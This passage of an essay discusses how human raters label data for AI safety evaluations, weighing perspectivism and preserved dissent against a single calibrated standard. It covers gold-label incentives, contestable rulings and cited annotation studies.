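Perspectivism is an approach that aims to preserve different raters' judgments in datasets. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) argue for it in *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers. They use the Sanskrit terms *niti* and *nyaya* to distinguish two ideas of justice. *Niti* is fairness through the consistent application of rules, while *nyaya* looks at what happens to people and tries to remove plain injustices. They argue that annotation programmes pursue *niti* at the expense of *nyaya*.

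They argue that a programme creates "ground truth" through its choices of raters, instructions and voting rules. Calling the result truth hides those choices, and treating dissent as error removes the evidence that anyone disagreed. They cite research on Twitter posts from Chicago in which residents of vulnerable neighbourhoods called more posts aggressive than student raters did. If the students had written the gold labels, the residents might have failed the entry test because of their local knowledge.

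The image study also suggests that guidelines leave out some of what raters consider. Its raters had categories for bias, sexual content and violence, and were told to concentrate on the image. In their comments, many also judged the intention behind the request that produced the image. Others objected to distorted faces or to images that didn't match the request. Wang and colleagues conclude that safety evaluations should account for this reasoning.

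A defender of training could draw the opposite conclusion. If a rater calls an image harmful because the software drew a face badly, the rating reflects the software's quality rather than harm, and a calibration round could correct this. The comments help distinguish such cases from objections the guideline should have anticipated. They don't show how common either kind is, because raters commented on only 16.8% of their ratings, a third of raters never commented, and ninety people wrote at least 35% of the comments.

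Perspectivists also have to say which dissent deserves weight. Maurer and colleagues cite earlier research in which more conservative raters rated anti-Black statements as less toxic than other raters did, and text in African American English as more toxic. This disagreement follows people's backgrounds and attitudes as plainly as the Chicago residents' does, but few perspectivists would want a filter to reflect it. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a statistical method that uses information about groups to separate systematic disagreement from careless mistakes. The method can show that dissent isn't random, but a team still needs an argument to decide whether the dissenters are right, for example that the Chicago residents know the local slang or would suffer the harm.

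### The case for one standard

Fairness is another argument for a common standard. Suppose 60% of raters would take down a certain joke, and each post goes to one randomly chosen rater. If two people post the joke, there is a 48% chance that one post stays up and the other comes down (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Neither person could have known in advance whether the joke was allowed, and the one whose post was removed can reasonably complain that the outcome depended on which rater reviewed it.

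Some tasks also need a single policy. Wang and colleagues sympathize with dissenting raters, but accept that developers have to comply with the law and that detailed instructions suit legal and policy definitions. They draw on a distinction by Röttger and colleagues between tasks where raters give their own opinions and tasks where they apply somebody else's rule. Judging the safety of a chatbot involves both. Raters should set their feelings aside when deciding whether a reply breaks a law on fireworks, but they need their own judgment to decide whether it insults someone.

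Citizens, raters and the people a rule is meant to protect can argue about what a common standard should say, rather than leaving it to one manager, and the raters can then apply the result. Ines might lose the argument about backhanded praise and still label it as the rule requires, much as a judge applies a law she would have voted against. This is a good answer to the perspectivists if dissenters really have somewhere to argue, but a weaker one if the rule is a single broad sentence, because somebody then makes the important decisions when ruling on particular items, after the public discussion has ended.

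### When dissent costs money

Raters won't reveal disagreement if it costs them pay. Munir and colleagues report that crowdworkers often say requesters disapprove of subjectivity and reject work that departs from instructions. Workers learn to guess what the requester wants, so agreement among them may show only that they guessed correctly.

Suppose a programme pays only raters who get at least 18 out of 20 hidden gold items right, and on average one gold item in ten is a backhanded compliment labeled "not demeaning". Ines disagrees with that label but gets everything else right. If she answers honestly, she will fall below the pass mark about a third of the time. She can't tell gold items from ordinary ones, so it is safest for her to call every backhanded compliment harmless. Her labels will then look the same as Tom's, and publishing every rater's answers won't reveal that she disagrees.

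*Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024) set out to give raters more of a voice. The study raised one group's pay from $15 to $18 an hour because the raters in that group worked quickly and agreed well with one another. The raise may have been well deserved, but it also gave them a milder incentive to keep agreeing.

For disputed kinds of item, a programme could ask raters both what the guideline requires and what they think themselves. The gold score would depend only on the first answer, and nobody would lose money over the second. The image study is somewhat encouraging because its raters gave noticeably different scores for harm to themselves and harm to others, though this doesn't prove they could separate a policy from their own opinion.

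### Keeping every label

The simplest compromise is to publish each rater's label beside the final one. A team can then act on a single decision while others can check who disagreed with it. The individual ratings in the chatbot dataset made it possible to compare groups on the lynching conversation and to count how often the experts overruled the majority.

After several calibration rounds, however, Tom and Ines may both give the manager's answer, and publishing their separate labels would not show what they first thought. A team that wants to preserve dissent should also keep the labels from before the first meeting.

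Some evidence suggests that individual labels can change decisions. Munir and colleagues describe jury learning, which predicts how differently composed groups of raters would judge a comment. Changing the composition altered 14% of toxicity classifications, though this doesn't show which jury is best. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters by how they label instead of by age or ethnicity, so it doesn't assume that all mothers would read Dana's card alike.

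Keeping every rating also keeps the mistaken ones. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they need better ways to distinguish sincere differences from errors and badly designed questions. They treated giving every conversation the same label as one sign of poor work. This probably caught raters who weren't reading, but it would also have caught a rater who sincerely found nothing unsafe.

### Recruiting varied raters before calibration

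If training produces a common standard, a team can at least have different people help form it. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues came closest to trying this. They hired two groups of four raters for ten weeks to label online comments for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and moral outrage. In three training sessions, the raters discussed examples and helped the researchers refine the definitions. The definitions then stayed fixed, and weekly meetings followed.

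Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.435 to 0.625. On the five labels also used in an earlier crowdsourcing job, alpha averaged 0.248 higher than in that job. The comparison wasn't controlled, and the researchers had also interviewed candidates, paid them by the hour and given them weeks of practice, so the discussions may explain only part of the difference.

The study by Schmer-Galunder and colleagues is an even weaker test of variety among raters. The researchers chose people for their work experience, their English and their ability to explain their reasoning. All seven who answered a survey at the end lived in the Minneapolis–Saint Paul area. Six called themselves liberal and one preferred not to say. One rater wrote that "Anything involving very far right politics was very difficult to remain unbiased." The researchers call for a wider range of viewpoints. Their study suggests that raters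 can help write usable definitions, but it can't show whether a politically mixed group would have written the same ones or agreed as closely.

Variety in a small group can also be superficial. If Ines is the only mother among five raters, the others may treat her opinion as what mothers in general think, or outvote her every time. A team could instead calibrate several groups separately, some mixed and some not, and compare the rules they write. If only the groups with mothers write a rule about backhanded praise, the team has learned that whom it recruits affects the guideline.

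### Contesting gold labels and publishing rulings

If raters cannot challenge gold labels, their programme lacks the shared standards of correction that the initiation account describes. They may only be learning to predict how the manager would judge, which is consistent with the habit account.

A programme could let raters challenge a gold label in writing, ask someone who didn't set the label to decide, and leave the item out of the raters' scores until then. There is little evidence for this approach. Munir and colleagues describe Wikibench, a platform on which communities discuss labels in threads and negotiate what they should be. Their paper shows that a label can remain open to argument, but it doesn't compare programmes with and without a right to challenge gold labels. The audit of Chinese policy labels offers indirect evidence that challenges would find errors, since it confirmed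 some of the objections that two trained raters had reached independently.

The case for publishing rulings also rests mainly on argument. Munir and colleagues find that programmes seldom record the small discretionary decisions raters make, such as what to do with a near miss. Outsiders can't dispute a decision that was never recorded. But publishing rulings could reveal sensitive information behind some company policies, and people who want to insult others without being caught could study the rulings for gaps. A company could publish most of its rulings and reasons with invented examples, while keeping the gold items secret.

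The company could then go back to the 1,000 citizens with a sample of those rulings, including the one on backhanded praise and Tom's objection to it. If 600 still rejected that ruling after reading both sides, the company would have to change it or stop saying that the guideline expresses the citizens' values on this point.
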